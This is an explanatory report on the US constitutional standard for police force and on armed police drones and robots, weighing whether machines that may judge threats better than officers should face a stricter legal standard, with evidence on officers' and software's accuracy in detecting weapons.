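# Should machines that judge better than people face a stricter legal standard for using force?

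## How does the law judge force used by police officers?

Police officers in the United States may grab, shock, shoot and sometimes kill people, and courts decide afterwards whether the force was lawful. The Supreme Court wrote the constitutional test with human officers in mind, who get frightened, have a second or two to decide, and make mistakes. Robots and drones that can carry weapons don't fit that description well. A person commands every use of force by a remotely operated machine, but an autonomous machine would itself decide when to use force and against whom. If such a machine saw better and reacted faster than an officer, and had no life to lose, it is not obvious that a court should forgive its mistakes as readily as an officer's. Some people would still hold machines to the officer's standard, while others want a stricter standard or a ban.

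All of them refer to the legal standard for police officers in their arguments, so this report explains that standard first. Most of it comes from three Supreme Court decisions.

### Shooting a suspect who runs

Under a common-law rule that American states adopted from England, an officer could kill a fleeing felon if there was no other way to catch him. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule on constitutional grounds in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985).

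One night in October 1974, two Memphis officers answered a call about a prowler. One of them, Elton Hymon, went behind the house and saw Edward Garner run across the yard to a six-foot chain-link fence. Hymon could see Garner's face and hands by flashlight. He thought Garner was 17 or 18 and was "reasonably sure" that he had no weapon. Hymon told him to halt. Garner started to climb the fence, and Hymon, convinced that Garner would get away, shot him in the back of the head. Garner was carrying ten dollars and a purse from the house.

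Tennessee's statute allowed this, but the Court held it unconstitutional insofar as it covered suspects like Garner. The Court started from the Fourth Amendment, which bars officials from making unreasonable searches or seizures. Shooting a person seizes him, and a seizure must be reasonable both in its grounds and in how officers carry it out. The Court then weighed the suspect's interest in his own life, and the public's interest in a trial, against the need to catch him.

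The resulting rule covers deadly force, meaning force likely to kill or seriously injure. An officer may use it to stop a suspect from escaping only if it is necessary and she has probable cause to think there is a significant risk that he will kill or badly hurt her or someone else. Probable cause means a reasonable basis in the known facts, well short of certainty. The officer must give a warning first if feasible.

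The Court thought the reasons for the old rule no longer applied, because it dated from a time when nearly every felony carried the death penalty, and police weapons had changed since. Tennessee and the city of Memphis objected that the new rule would force officers into impossible split-second evaluations of facts they could not know. The Court disagreed, saying that officers already made judgments about as hard as this one and that states with similar rules had not found them difficult to apply.

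### The reasonable officer on the scene

Four years later, the justices were more sympathetic to officers' split-second judgments, in a case that involved no shooting. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction starting and had a friend drive him to a convenience store for orange juice. The line was long, so he hurried back out. An officer named Connor thought this was suspicious and stopped the car. The friend explained about the sugar reaction. Graham got out, ran around the car twice and passed out on the curb. A backup officer assumed he was drunk. Officers handcuffed him, pushed his face down on the hood of the car, threw him headfirst into a police car and refused to let him have juice that another friend had brought. When they learned that nothing had happened at the store, they drove him home. He had a broken foot, cut wrists, a bruised forehead and an injured shoulder.

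The lower courts ruled against Graham under a test that included whether the officers had acted in good faith or "maliciously and sadistically". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989) rejected that test and sent the case back. Whenever officers are accused of using excessive force, deadly or not, in an arrest, stop or other seizure of a free person, courts must now ask whether the force was objectively reasonable given the facts facing the officers. An officer's intentions, good or evil, do not change whether the force was constitutional.

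The Court named three factors for judges and juries to look at:

- how serious the suspected crime is;
- whether the suspect is an immediate threat to the officers or to anyone else;
- whether he is actively resisting arrest or trying to evade it by flight.

The Court gave no formula for weighing these factors. It said that reasonableness here has no "precise definition or mechanical application", and courts may also consider facts beyond the list.

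Two instructions in *Graham* matter more for machines than the factors do. First, a court must take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", so it considers what the officer knew or could perceive and ignores what people learned later. Second, courts must allow for the fact that officers often make "split-second judgments" in circumstances that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving". An officer may therefore weigh the facts available at the time less well than a calm person would and still act lawfully. This latitude is usually what lawyers mean by deference to the police. It fits the facts of *Graham* somewhat poorly, because officers used much of the force after the man was handcuffed.

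Together, these instructions make up the reasonable officer standard, which permits a range of conduct. The Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), which train federal officers, ask whether a reasonable officer *could* believe, on all the facts, that the force was reasonable. If two officers faced the same man with the same knife, one might wait behind a car door and the other might fire, and both could be within the law.

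An officer need not choose the least forceful means that would have worked. The Supreme Court accepted in *Graham* that a push or shove could be lawful even if a judge later thought it unnecessary. In *Scott v. Henrich* (1994), the federal appeals court for the western states reasoned that requiring the least intrusive alternative would demand "superhuman judgment" of officers, who need only stay within the range of what is reasonable. *Garner* uses the word "necessary" about stopping an escape, and courts have not turned it into a general duty to try everything milder first. A warning or another effort to control the encounter still counts in the officer's favor, and ignoring an obvious alternative can count against her, but neither decides the case.

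### How far back a court may look

*Graham* left room for argument about how far back courts should look when judging an officer's use of force. Some federal appeals courts considered only the moment of danger when judging a shooting. Police1's *SCOTUS year in review*, written for police readers, lists the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Circuits as following this "moment of threat" rule. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

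In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped a rental car because of unpaid tolls. The driver, Ashtian Barnes, had no license with him and rummaged through papers. Felix said he smelled marijuana. He had Barnes open the trunk from the driver's seat, then told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn, shouted twice at Barnes not to move, and fired two shots into the car. Felix's head was above the roof and he could not see inside. Barnes managed to stop the car but was dead by the time backup arrived. The car had been in motion for about five seconds, and Felix had fired his first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill.

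The trial court and the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, looked only at those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because a man clinging to a moving car can reasonably fear for his life. The trial judge remarked that a "more robust examination" might have helped, but considered himself bound by the rule.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, called this putting on "chronological blinders". Courts must consider the totality of the circumstances, with no time limit, although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Earlier events can help either side. In Kagan's main example, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), an officer shot a driver whose car had come almost to a standstill. The Court had upheld the shots, which look hard to defend in isolation, in part because the driver had just spent five minutes fleeing, at speeds that sometimes passed 100 miles an hour,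 and was still trying to get away.

*Barnes* left open the bigger question of whether, or how, an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" counts, an issue lawyers call officer-created jeopardy. Felix was in danger because he had jumped onto a moving car. His lawyers argued that an officer does not lose the right to defend himself because of an earlier mistake. The Supreme Court declined to decide the issue because the lower courts had never reached it. It would matter a good deal for a machine, because people decide so much of a machine's conduct before it arrives at a scene.

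The decision also did not reduce deference to officers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a concurrence that three other justices joined, considered an officer's options when a driver pulls away from a stop. The officer can let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tires or grab hold of the car, and Kavanaugh found serious danger in each. He cited a newspaper database that lists more than 500 bystanders killed in police chases between 2017 and 2022. He wrote that judges should remember how different a split-second decision on the road is from a review in chambers.

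The later rulings in the same case suggest how much freedom the wider test leaves to judges. In 2024 Judge Patrick Higginbotham of the Fifth Circuit applied the old rule under protest, adding that he would have found the shooting unreasonable on the totality of the circumstances. In September 2025, when he was free to use that test, he wrote the opinion upholding the shooting, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025). The panel pointed to the ignored commands, the sudden flight on a busy freeway and the risk to Felix and the public, according to 600 Camp's *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025), a post on a legal blog. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, complained that the court had ruled without asking the parties for new briefs. In November the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with no judge requesting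 a vote. That order appears in Fomby Law Firm's *Supplemental Appendix* (2026), which Barnes's mother filed with her second petition to the Supreme Court.

Other deadly-force cases since *Barnes* have gone both ways:

- In December 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025) revived a suit against a Texas officer who had shot a man running from police. Eight judges voted for the full court to rehear it, short of a majority, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026) order denying the request.
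- The Sixth Circuit also declined in February 2026 to rehear a case, from Lansing, Michigan, that involved *Barnes* and a second round of shots. Eight judges wrote or joined a single dissent, as listed in the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).
- A Los Angeles officer who shot a man with a knife must face a jury over her last two shots, after the Supreme Court left an appeals ruling in place. The news is in Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer* (2026).
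- In November 2026 the justices also left standing a ruling for a Minnesota trooper who shot Ricky Cobb as Cobb tried to drive off with another trooper leaning into his car, according to Police1's *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal, ending lawsuit against Minn. troopers* (2026).

A court that refuses to hear a case does not decide whether the lower court was right, so the last two items are weaker evidence than their headlines suggest. The close votes in the first two are better evidence that judges still disagree about how to apply the standard.

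### Four sets of rules for one shooting

At least four bodies of law determine whether a police shooting is legal, and the same shooting can be legal under one and illegal under another.

*Garner*, *Graham* and *Barnes* were all **civil suits under the Constitution**. The injured person or their family seeks money under a federal statute, Section 1983, and the suit cannot send anyone to prison. A plaintiff who proves a violation may still collect nothing from the officer, because qualified immunity protects officials who broke no clearly established rule.

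**Criminal law** requires prosecutors to prove an offense such as murder or manslaughter beyond a reasonable doubt and to overcome any defenses the state gives officers. A Memphis grand jury took no action over Garner's death, years before the Supreme Court found shootings like his unconstitutional. A Houston grand jury declined to charge Felix.

**State statutes** can limit police force more strictly than the Constitution does, and some now require that deadly force be necessary. A statute cannot authorize force that the Constitution forbids, as Tennessee's tried to do.

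**Department policy** is usually the most detailed layer, and a chief can change it without waiting for a court or a legislature. An officer who breaks it risks discipline or dismissal but does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Policy can also influence constitutional law. By the time of *Garner*, the FBI and the New York police allowed officers to fire only to prevent death or grievous bodily harm. The Supreme Court cited a survey in which 86.8% of departmental and municipal policies explicitly did not allow deadly force against just any felon, and the justices took this as evidence that police could work under a tighter rule. If departments write strict rules for their robots, those rules might one day provide the same kind of evidence.

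### A phone mistaken for a gun

Suppose a dispatcher reports that a man in a gray jacket has just robbed a store at gunpoint. Two streets away, after dark, an officer finds a man in a gray jacket, draws her gun and shouts at him to show his hands. He spins around, raises something dark to chest height and points it at her, and she fires. The object was a phone he was using to film her, and he was not the robber.

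The crime is severe, and a court would judge it as she reasonably understood it at the time. (In *Graham* the Court compared an arrest of the wrong person, which is constitutional if the officer had probable cause.) Resistance adds little here, since turning around is at most a poor way of obeying. The case depends almost entirely on the immediate threat. A reasonable officer, in that light and with that report in mind, could probably have taken the object for a gun. The fact that it was a phone doesn't count against her, because that is known only in hindsight. She might have ducked behind her car and waited for a better look, but that does not settle the matter either, because she did not have to choose the least forceful means. A court would quite likely find the shooting lawful, although the man was innocent and unarmed.

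Suppose the call were about loud music, it was noon, and she had watched him talk into the phone for a minute. Her belief might be just as honest, but honesty is not the test, and after *Barnes* a court would have to consider that minute. If instead she had run up to him in the dark without saying she was police, and startled him into turning, the court would face the question that *Barnes* left open.

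Even in the first version, her department could discipline her for giving up cover, and a prosecutor would have to review the shooting under state law. But the man's family would probably lose their constitutional claim.

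## What machines able to use force do police have, and what rules apply to them?

American police fly drones over many cities and send robots into buildings ahead of officers. Very few of these machines carry anything meant to hurt a person. When police have used one that does, a human chose the target and gave the command. There is no documented case, in the United States or abroad, of police letting a machine use force against someone without a human making the decision, though police already use several of the parts such a machine would need.

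### How much the machines decide

*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) treats autonomy as a spectrum. At one end, a person steers the machine remotely, perhaps with help such as software that keeps it from hitting a wall. Further along, a person sends the machine somewhere and watches, ready to override it. At the far end, a person sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a parking lot, and the machine does the rest unsupervised.

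Different functions of one machine can fall at different points on this spectrum, so it helps to look at each separately. For example, a drone may fly itself to an address while its operator controls everything else.

| Machine | Movement | Detection | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot | A person steers it | A person watches the camera | Normally none; a person triggers anything attached to it |
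| Patrol robot | Can patrol by itself | Software can read license plates or flag a person in a closed area | Normally none |
| First-responder drone | Can launch and fly itself while an operator oversees it | People watch the video; some models read license plates | Normally none |
| School drone | A distant pilot flies it | A teacher can raise the alarm | The pilot decides |
| Taser drone, as Axon's chief executive imagined it | Launches itself | Software listens for gunshots and looks for muzzle flashes | Police decide from a distance |

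A machine that will fire unless a human stops it is autonomous, even if a supervisor is watching, because the machine selects whom to shoot and when.

### Drones that answer emergency calls

Most police drones are flying cameras. More than 1,400 American departments had drones by 2023, and the drones "generally … don't carry weapons", according to a Marshall Project description quoted in Axios' *NOPD to begin using drones* (2023).

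Police use of drones has recently grown through "drone as first responder" programs, in which a drone flies to an emergency call and often arrives before the officers. Police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from their headquarters roof in 2018, and by 2023 the drones had responded to more than 16,000 calls. TechSpot reported in 2026 that newer drones launch themselves from docking stations, so one operator can oversee several. In Dearborn, near Detroit, police are deploying drones that can reach an incident in about two and a half minutes.

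A pilot must normally keep a drone in sight, so flying one across town from a desk requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Isaacs and colleagues counted 225 agencies with such waivers in 2023. TechSpot, citing figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the waivers they needed for a first-responder program by February 2026. The FAA sped up the process in April 2025, and over the next ten months it issued more waivers than in the previous seven years.

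The thousand-agency figure overstates how many police departments run drone programs, because it includes fire departments and emergency managers, and because an agency can hold a waiver without running a program. *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that hundreds of local police departments have waivers for drones that navigate with AI.

An analysis of Chula Vista's drone flights found that the city often sent drones to calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. If a department armed a similar fleet, many of its drones would arrive at scenes where there is little reason to use any force under the *Graham* factors.

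### San Francisco and Oakland

In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. When San Francisco took up the subject in 2022, this was the only time American police had used a robot to kill someone, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organization.

A new California law required police departments to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for using it. During that process, police in Oakland and San Francisco asked for permission to use force with robots. Oakland's department dropped its request in October 2022.

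San Francisco's request went to a vote. Its draft policy, as quoted by EFF, which campaigned against it, allowed police to use a robot for deadly force only when the risk to life was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD". The wording is muddled, since a risk cannot outweigh an option. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* for the Associated Press, described the approved policy as covering extreme situations in which lives were at stake and there was no alternative. On that reading, the city's rule for robots would have been stricter than the constitutional rule for its officers, who need not try every milder option first.

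San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3 on November 29, 2022, then reversed itself in early December after a public backlash. EFF says San Francisco was the first city to ban police from using deadly force by robot, but considers the ban too narrow. It wants cities to ban police from using either deadly or less-lethal force with robots or drones.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser, had a board of 12 outside advisers on the ethics of its products, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board spent more than a year considering a plan for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022, a majority advised the company against even a pilot study.

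A few weeks later, a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days after the attack, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing the drone to stop mass shootings, a use the board had never considered. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that nine of the board's 12 members resigned within a week, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner", and that Axon paused the project.

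The former members set out their reasons in a report in January 2023. They were concerned about surveillance, because the drones would rely on sensors listening for gunshots in schools, and Black students are more likely than others to attend heavily monitored schools. They also worried that police might use force more often, because operators would see a figure on a screen and might share the decision with others, and so might feel less responsible. This worry comes from research on military drones, and nobody has tested it on police. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, and Max Isaacs, who worked with it, make the same argument in *Regulating Police Robots*, but concede that a calmer setting with several officers might also produce cooler decisions. The former members recommended that a human should always make the decision to use force.

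Axon argued that Tasers on drones would replace bullets. It estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone in 57% of the fatal shootings in a Washington Post database, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. Even if the figure is right, the drones would not always have worked.

Smith's 2019 book had described how such a drone might work. In his fictional daycare shooting, an algorithm detects gunfire and launches a small drone, which uses computer vision to search for muzzle flashes. Police then fire the Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the first shot. The force is under human command, as the board wanted. But an officer with two seconds can hardly do more than accept what the software has detected, so a detection error could easily lead the officer to use force wrongly.

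### Drones against school shooters

Campus Guardian Angel, a smaller company based in Austin, Texas, has taken up the idea of stopping school shooters with drones. It stores the drones in boxes inside schools. When a teacher raises the alarm, pilots at the company's headquarters fly the drones at the attacker, aiming to reach them within 15 seconds.

According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), the pilot first speaks through the drone and orders the person to stop. If that fails, the pilot can use sirens and strobe lights, spray pepper gel or ram the attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls these drones "nonlethal" but gives their ramming speed as 60 miles an hour, which makes the label somewhat doubtful.

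Florida was the first state to fund and test the drones, according to LaGrone (2026), in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. Deltona High School, which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 of them (Blad, 2026). It became the first school with the system, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. The Inquirer counted at least nine schools due to have the drones in 2026: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The Georgia count was uncertain because the schools were still deciding whether to join, and one of the five first selected had dropped out and another had taken its place, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*.

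No one had used the drones in a real attack when these programs began. EFF objects that in the public demonstrations, the drones crash into stationary mannequins. It argues that in a real corridor, a drone might hit a bystander, or the gunman might shoot at the drone and hit children running away behind it. No one knows whether the drones would save lives on balance.

The pilots work for a company and not for a police force, so the constitutional rules for officers may not fit them neatly.

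### Skydio and New Orleans

Skydio, one of the main suppliers of drones to American police, wrote in 2020 that "we will not put weapons on our drones". Its chief executive, Adam Bry, retreated from this in a podcast interview in June 2026. Asked about the military, he said he had "gotten some things wrong" and that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the drones. EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict any of its customers. Bry did not go that far, but he gave no sign of wanting a separate rule for police.

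The same month, a police manual in New Orleans appeared to open the door to armed drones. The story comes from 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, which compared three versions:

- The manual of February 2024 banned weapons of any kind on the department's drones.
- The version dated June 21, 2026 banned them "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police".
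- The version dated July 1, 2026 banned weapons again and added hazardous materials.

In April a police captain told the city council that the drones in the French Quarter carried no weapons. On June 24 the council voted 4 to 3 to pay for more of them. Around that time, activists noticed the new wording on the department's website and began calling council members. The wording disappeared on June 30. The department told 404 Media that it had posted an early draft and that it "will not be equipping drones with weapons", but it did not explain how the draft got online.

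The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026) preserves the June text, which reads more like a loose exception than a plan. It doesn't name a weapon, separate lethal from less-lethal force or say what would justify approval. It does forbid flights that would break FAA regulations and the use of "specialized weapons" against people at protests and special events. Still, while that text applied, one official's signature would have been the only local safeguard.

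### Armed police robots abroad

Police in other countries have put less-lethal weapons on robots. Isaacs and colleagues list pepper spray, tear gas, paintballs and an electrically charged riot-control tool. Israeli riot police showed a paintball-firing robot at a defense exhibition in Tel Aviv in 2010. In Tunisia, police used robots to enforce a pandemic curfew, which suggests that machines could start giving people orders well before anyone trusts them with weapons.

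### What the law allows

The main federal limit is Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. It forbids anyone to operate a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorizes it, and sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The definition of "dangerous weapon" comes from a criminal statute about weapons in federal buildings and covers things used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury.

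A gun clearly meets that definition. Pepper gel may not, and a Taser is arguable. The section doesn't cover ground robots, because they aren't aircraft, and the FAA does not generally regulate flights inside buildings such as schools. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, told 404 Media that he didn't see how arming police drones could be legal. He is probably right about drones that carry guns outdoors without FAA authorization, but it's less clear that he is right about other armed drones.

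State laws on police drones and robots are patchy. In 2023 Isaacs and colleagues found that 20 states had laws on police drones, nearly all of which required warrants for gathering evidence. Only seven states had addressed weapons on drones: Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Minnesota, North Dakota, Utah and Virginia. They also found almost no regulation of ground robots.

North Dakota has since written rules for robots too. Its first drone bill would have banned all weapons, but an amendment narrowed the ban to lethal ones and left police free to use Tasers, rubber bullets and pepper spray, as Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) reported. Ten years later legislators passed the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) without a single vote against it. Under this law:

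- a police drone may not carry a lethal weapon;
- a robot may use a lethal weapon against a person only to prevent an imminent and substantial risk of death or serious injury, and only where an officer could legally use lethal force;
- a human must directly control any weapon on a robot, and any less-lethal weapon on a drone, and the weapon must be impossible to activate autonomously;
- a police agency must adopt a policy on force by drones and robots, stating who can authorize it, before it authorizes any.

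For deadly force by robots, the North Dakota law comes close to parity, the position that machines should follow the same rules on force as human officers. It may be slightly stricter because it requires an imminent risk, while *Garner* allows an officer to shoot some dangerous suspects to prevent their escape. A human always makes the decision to use deadly force.

The law defines a robot as a machine that operates at least partly "without real-time human control". Read literally, its limits on lethal weapons might not cover a bomb-disposal robot that an officer steers the whole time, which is the kind of machine Dallas police used.

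The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) include a stricter earlier draft, proposed by Representative Jared Hendrix. It would have allowed deadly force by drone or robot only when it was immediately necessary, no reasonable alternative existed and, except in emergencies, a supervising officer had approved it. The agency would have had to report each use to the attorney general within 24 hours. The committee replaced the whole text on the day of the hearing. Police witnesses had objected to the bill, but their written testimony was about warrants and surveillance, so it isn't evidence that legislators considered a stricter test for deadly force and found it unworkable.

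In 2024 California's legislature passed a much broader ban, AB 2681, which would have made it an offense to make, sell or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon, with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). He gave the example of an armed suspect behind a barricade, whom police sometimes drive into the open with less-lethal force from a remotely operated robot. This example supports exempting remotely operated machines with less-lethal weapons, but it does little to justify exempting lethal or autonomous ones.

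State legislatures passed many drone laws in 2026, mostly on subjects other than armed police machines. By June, 38 states had introduced drone bills and 23 had enacted laws, according to a consultancy's survey, *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (Klein and Williams, 2026). The main themes were stopping hostile drones, restricting flights over places such as schools and prisons, and keeping foreign-made drones out of government purchases. Ohio's new law on police drones deals with search warrants (Police1, *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*, 2026). The survey could have missed a minor bill on armed police machines, but EFF was still asking for one at the end of November. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote that people across the country were realizing they had no laws protecting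 them from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too broad for drones, given the federal limit and the state laws, but it is close to true for ground robots in most states.

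## How well do machines judge threats and aim, compared with officers?

The case for a stricter standard depends on a machine that judges better than an officer. No police force appears to have one yet, and it is hard to tell how close engineers are to building one. Criminologists and psychologists have studied officers' shooting for decades, and computer scientists have tested how well software finds guns in pictures. But the two kinds of study rarely use the same scenes, so most comparisons between officers and machines are indirect.

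Judgment is also several abilities, which needn't come together. The officer who took a man's phone for a gun had to do five things:

- detect that he was holding something;
- identify it as a weapon or as something harmless;
- predict what he was about to do;
- choose a response, such as shooting, shouting or taking cover;
- hit him, if she fired, and nobody else.

A machine might aim much better than an officer but be no better at telling a phone from a gun. Its better aim would then mostly make it more likely to hit people it had mistaken for threats.

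### Detecting an object

Software has a clear advantage in endurance. It can watch many camera feeds all night, whereas people monitoring them are prone to mistakes late at night, according to *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025). Isaacs and colleagues write that robots also don't get tired or distracted, and that they can carry thermal cameras.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras. It found 90.2% of the weapons in a test on 2,191 images that it had not been trained on. That is a good score, but the developers ran the test themselves.

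Detection software can miss a gun in video because the gun usually fills very little of the frame, and a hand, another person or blur can hide it. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) proposes that software consider the person's posture as well as the object, which officers probably do without thinking.

Darkness makes detection harder for software too. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a program that detects people, and it performed worse in darker scenes. On some measures, it also detected lighter-skinned people more reliably than darker-skinned people. The study was about cars, but an armed machine would also have to detect bystanders, and it can't avoid hitting someone it has overlooked.

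On this evidence, a machine would do better than a guard who has to watch forty screens, but perhaps not better than an officer who is already looking at one man's hands. There seems to be no published test of the second comparison.

### Telling a gun from a phone

Officers sometimes mistake a harmless object or movement for a threat. *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department* (2015), which George Fachner and Steven Carter wrote for the U.S. Justice Department, found that this had happened in about half of the police shootings of unarmed people that it reviewed.

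Psychologists have mostly studied these mistakes to find out whether race affects them. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a video game that showed photographs of Black and white men, each holding a gun or something harmless such as a phone. The player had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" quickly. Players shot armed Black men faster than armed white men. When given less time, they also shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll's team tested police officers. The officers' speed showed the same racial pattern, but their mistakes mostly did not.

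Pressing a button is a poor imitation of firing a gun, so other researchers used simulators with realistic video, but their results conflict. *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) found that officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. The officers may have feared the consequences of shooting a Black person.

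Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, tested 659 Milwaukee officers in eight kinds of scene, such as a traffic stop or a shoplifting call. In most of them, an actor reached into a pocket, bag or glove box and pulled out a gun or something harmless. Some actors cooperated, and others cursed and argued first. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white suspects, but only when the suspects were not hostile. A critical post on the blog Replication Index (2025), written with ChatGPT, puts the ratio at about 1.5, with a plausible range from 1.0 (no difference) to 2.0.

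The researchers also fitted a mathematical model to the officers' decisions. In this model, an officer starts with some inclination to shoot and takes in evidence until it passes a threshold. The type of scene and the suspect's behavior changed the starting inclination, before officers had seen the object. Race affected how officers took in evidence once the object was visible, so it seems to influence how they identify the object.

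*The MMRMA Deadly Force Project* (Aveni, 2008) used ambiguous scenes and found that officers' decisions varied with suspects' age, gender and clothing as well as ethnicity. The officers' experience made little difference.

Records of real encounters don't settle whether race affects officers' decisions to shoot. In *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues compared 207 shootings by Dallas police with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns but did not shoot. Among these incidents, Black people were less likely than white people to be shot. But if officers draw their guns on Black people in less dangerous situations, that alone would lower the share of those people who are shot.

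In testing, 94.3% of the security-camera detector's alarms were correct, so about 6 in 100 were false. However, four-fifths of the test images contained a weapon. On a street where hardly anyone is holding a gun, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

The accuracy of commercial products is mostly secret. The ACLU of Florida complains that the public lacks full error rates for two of them, ZeroEyes and Evolv, and that Evolv refused to let an outside testing group buy a scanner. A ZeroEyes analyst checks every alert before it goes out, and ZeroEyes (2025) writes in its marketing that "AI alone shouldn't make life-critical calls". Human review doesn't always help. For example, police near Baltimore handcuffed a student after software mistook his bag of chips for a gun.

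The most relevant independent tests use video from officers' body cameras, which is shaky, dark and often blurred. In *EgoPolice* (2026), Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues gathered 185 hours of it from three states and Washington, D.C., and tested 12 AI models on it. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that the best models correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Even the best had trouble noticing a drawn weapon. The test is limited here because it asked about officers' actions, including whether an officer had drawn a gun, and not about what suspects were holding. The models it names, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, also came out in 2025, and newer ones might do considerably better.

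Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems, including models from 2026, on 27 British body-camera recordings. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events that the systems reported, such as an officer using a Taser, were not in the recordings. Every system had the most trouble with recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. The sample is small and leans toward notorious incidents, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary police work.

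The same paper presents KnifeHunter, which British police use to match a photograph of a knife against a catalog. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well it ranks the right knife, it scored 86.5 on moderately difficult photographs and 65.3 on hard ones, with odd angles, clutter and bad light. KnifeHunter only identifies which knife is in a photograph, a different task from deciding whether an object is a knife. Still, the hard photographs look more like what an armed robot would see.

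The experiments on officers raise the question of whether weapon detectors mistake Black people's phones for guns more often than white people's. There seems to be no published answer. Mustafa and Husain did not label the race of the people in their recordings, and they warn that finding no disparity in a test without those labels is not evidence that there is none.

In the best example of a machine helping someone identify an object, a person made the identification. A caller in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun, and the operator of a police drone saw that it was a lighter and told the officers on their way. The city's drones reach life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground, according to police figures that Isaacs and colleagues cite. The camera gave the operator an early look without exposing him to gunfire. This supports sending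 cameras ahead of officers, but it offers little evidence about whether software could have recognized the lighter.

### Predicting what a person will do

Officers often shoot based on a prediction because they can't react fast enough to wait for the suspect to act. J. Pete Blair and colleagues measured officers' reaction times in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (2011). Officers aimed training guns at a volunteer playing an armed suspect, who then either surrendered or raised his own gun and fired. The suspects took 0.38 seconds on average to shoot, and the officers took 0.39 seconds to shoot back, even though they were already aiming and expected trouble.

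An officer who waits until she sees the suspect raise a gun will therefore fire at about the same time as he does, or later. To fire first, she has to shoot before she is sure, and some of the people she shoots will have been reaching for a wallet.

A machine's speed could help most by reducing how much it has to predict. KnifeHunter can process up to 50 images a second on an ordinary cloud computer. A machine that recognized guns at that rate could wait until the gun was in view, even if it compared several frames to avoid a false alarm. It would still have to predict what a man intends when his weapon is already visible, such as when he is holding a gun to a hostage or standing over someone with a knife.

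Software that interprets a whole scene is much slower than software that recognizes an object. The body-camera systems took 24 to 39 seconds to process each minute of video. That is fast enough for reviewing footage the next day but too slow to be of use in a shooting.

Video-analysis software is also not very accurate. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) tested general-purpose models on videos of crimes and of ordinary life, and the best model put 65% of them in the right category. In uncertain cases, the models tended to label the video normal. Other models flag too much. One model tested in *VESSI* (2026), a study of surveillance software, flagged 83% of the frames it analyzed, probably because it gives a positive answer too readily. An armed machine that relied on the first kind of model would fail to protect some people, and one that relied on the second would threaten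 many people who posed no danger.

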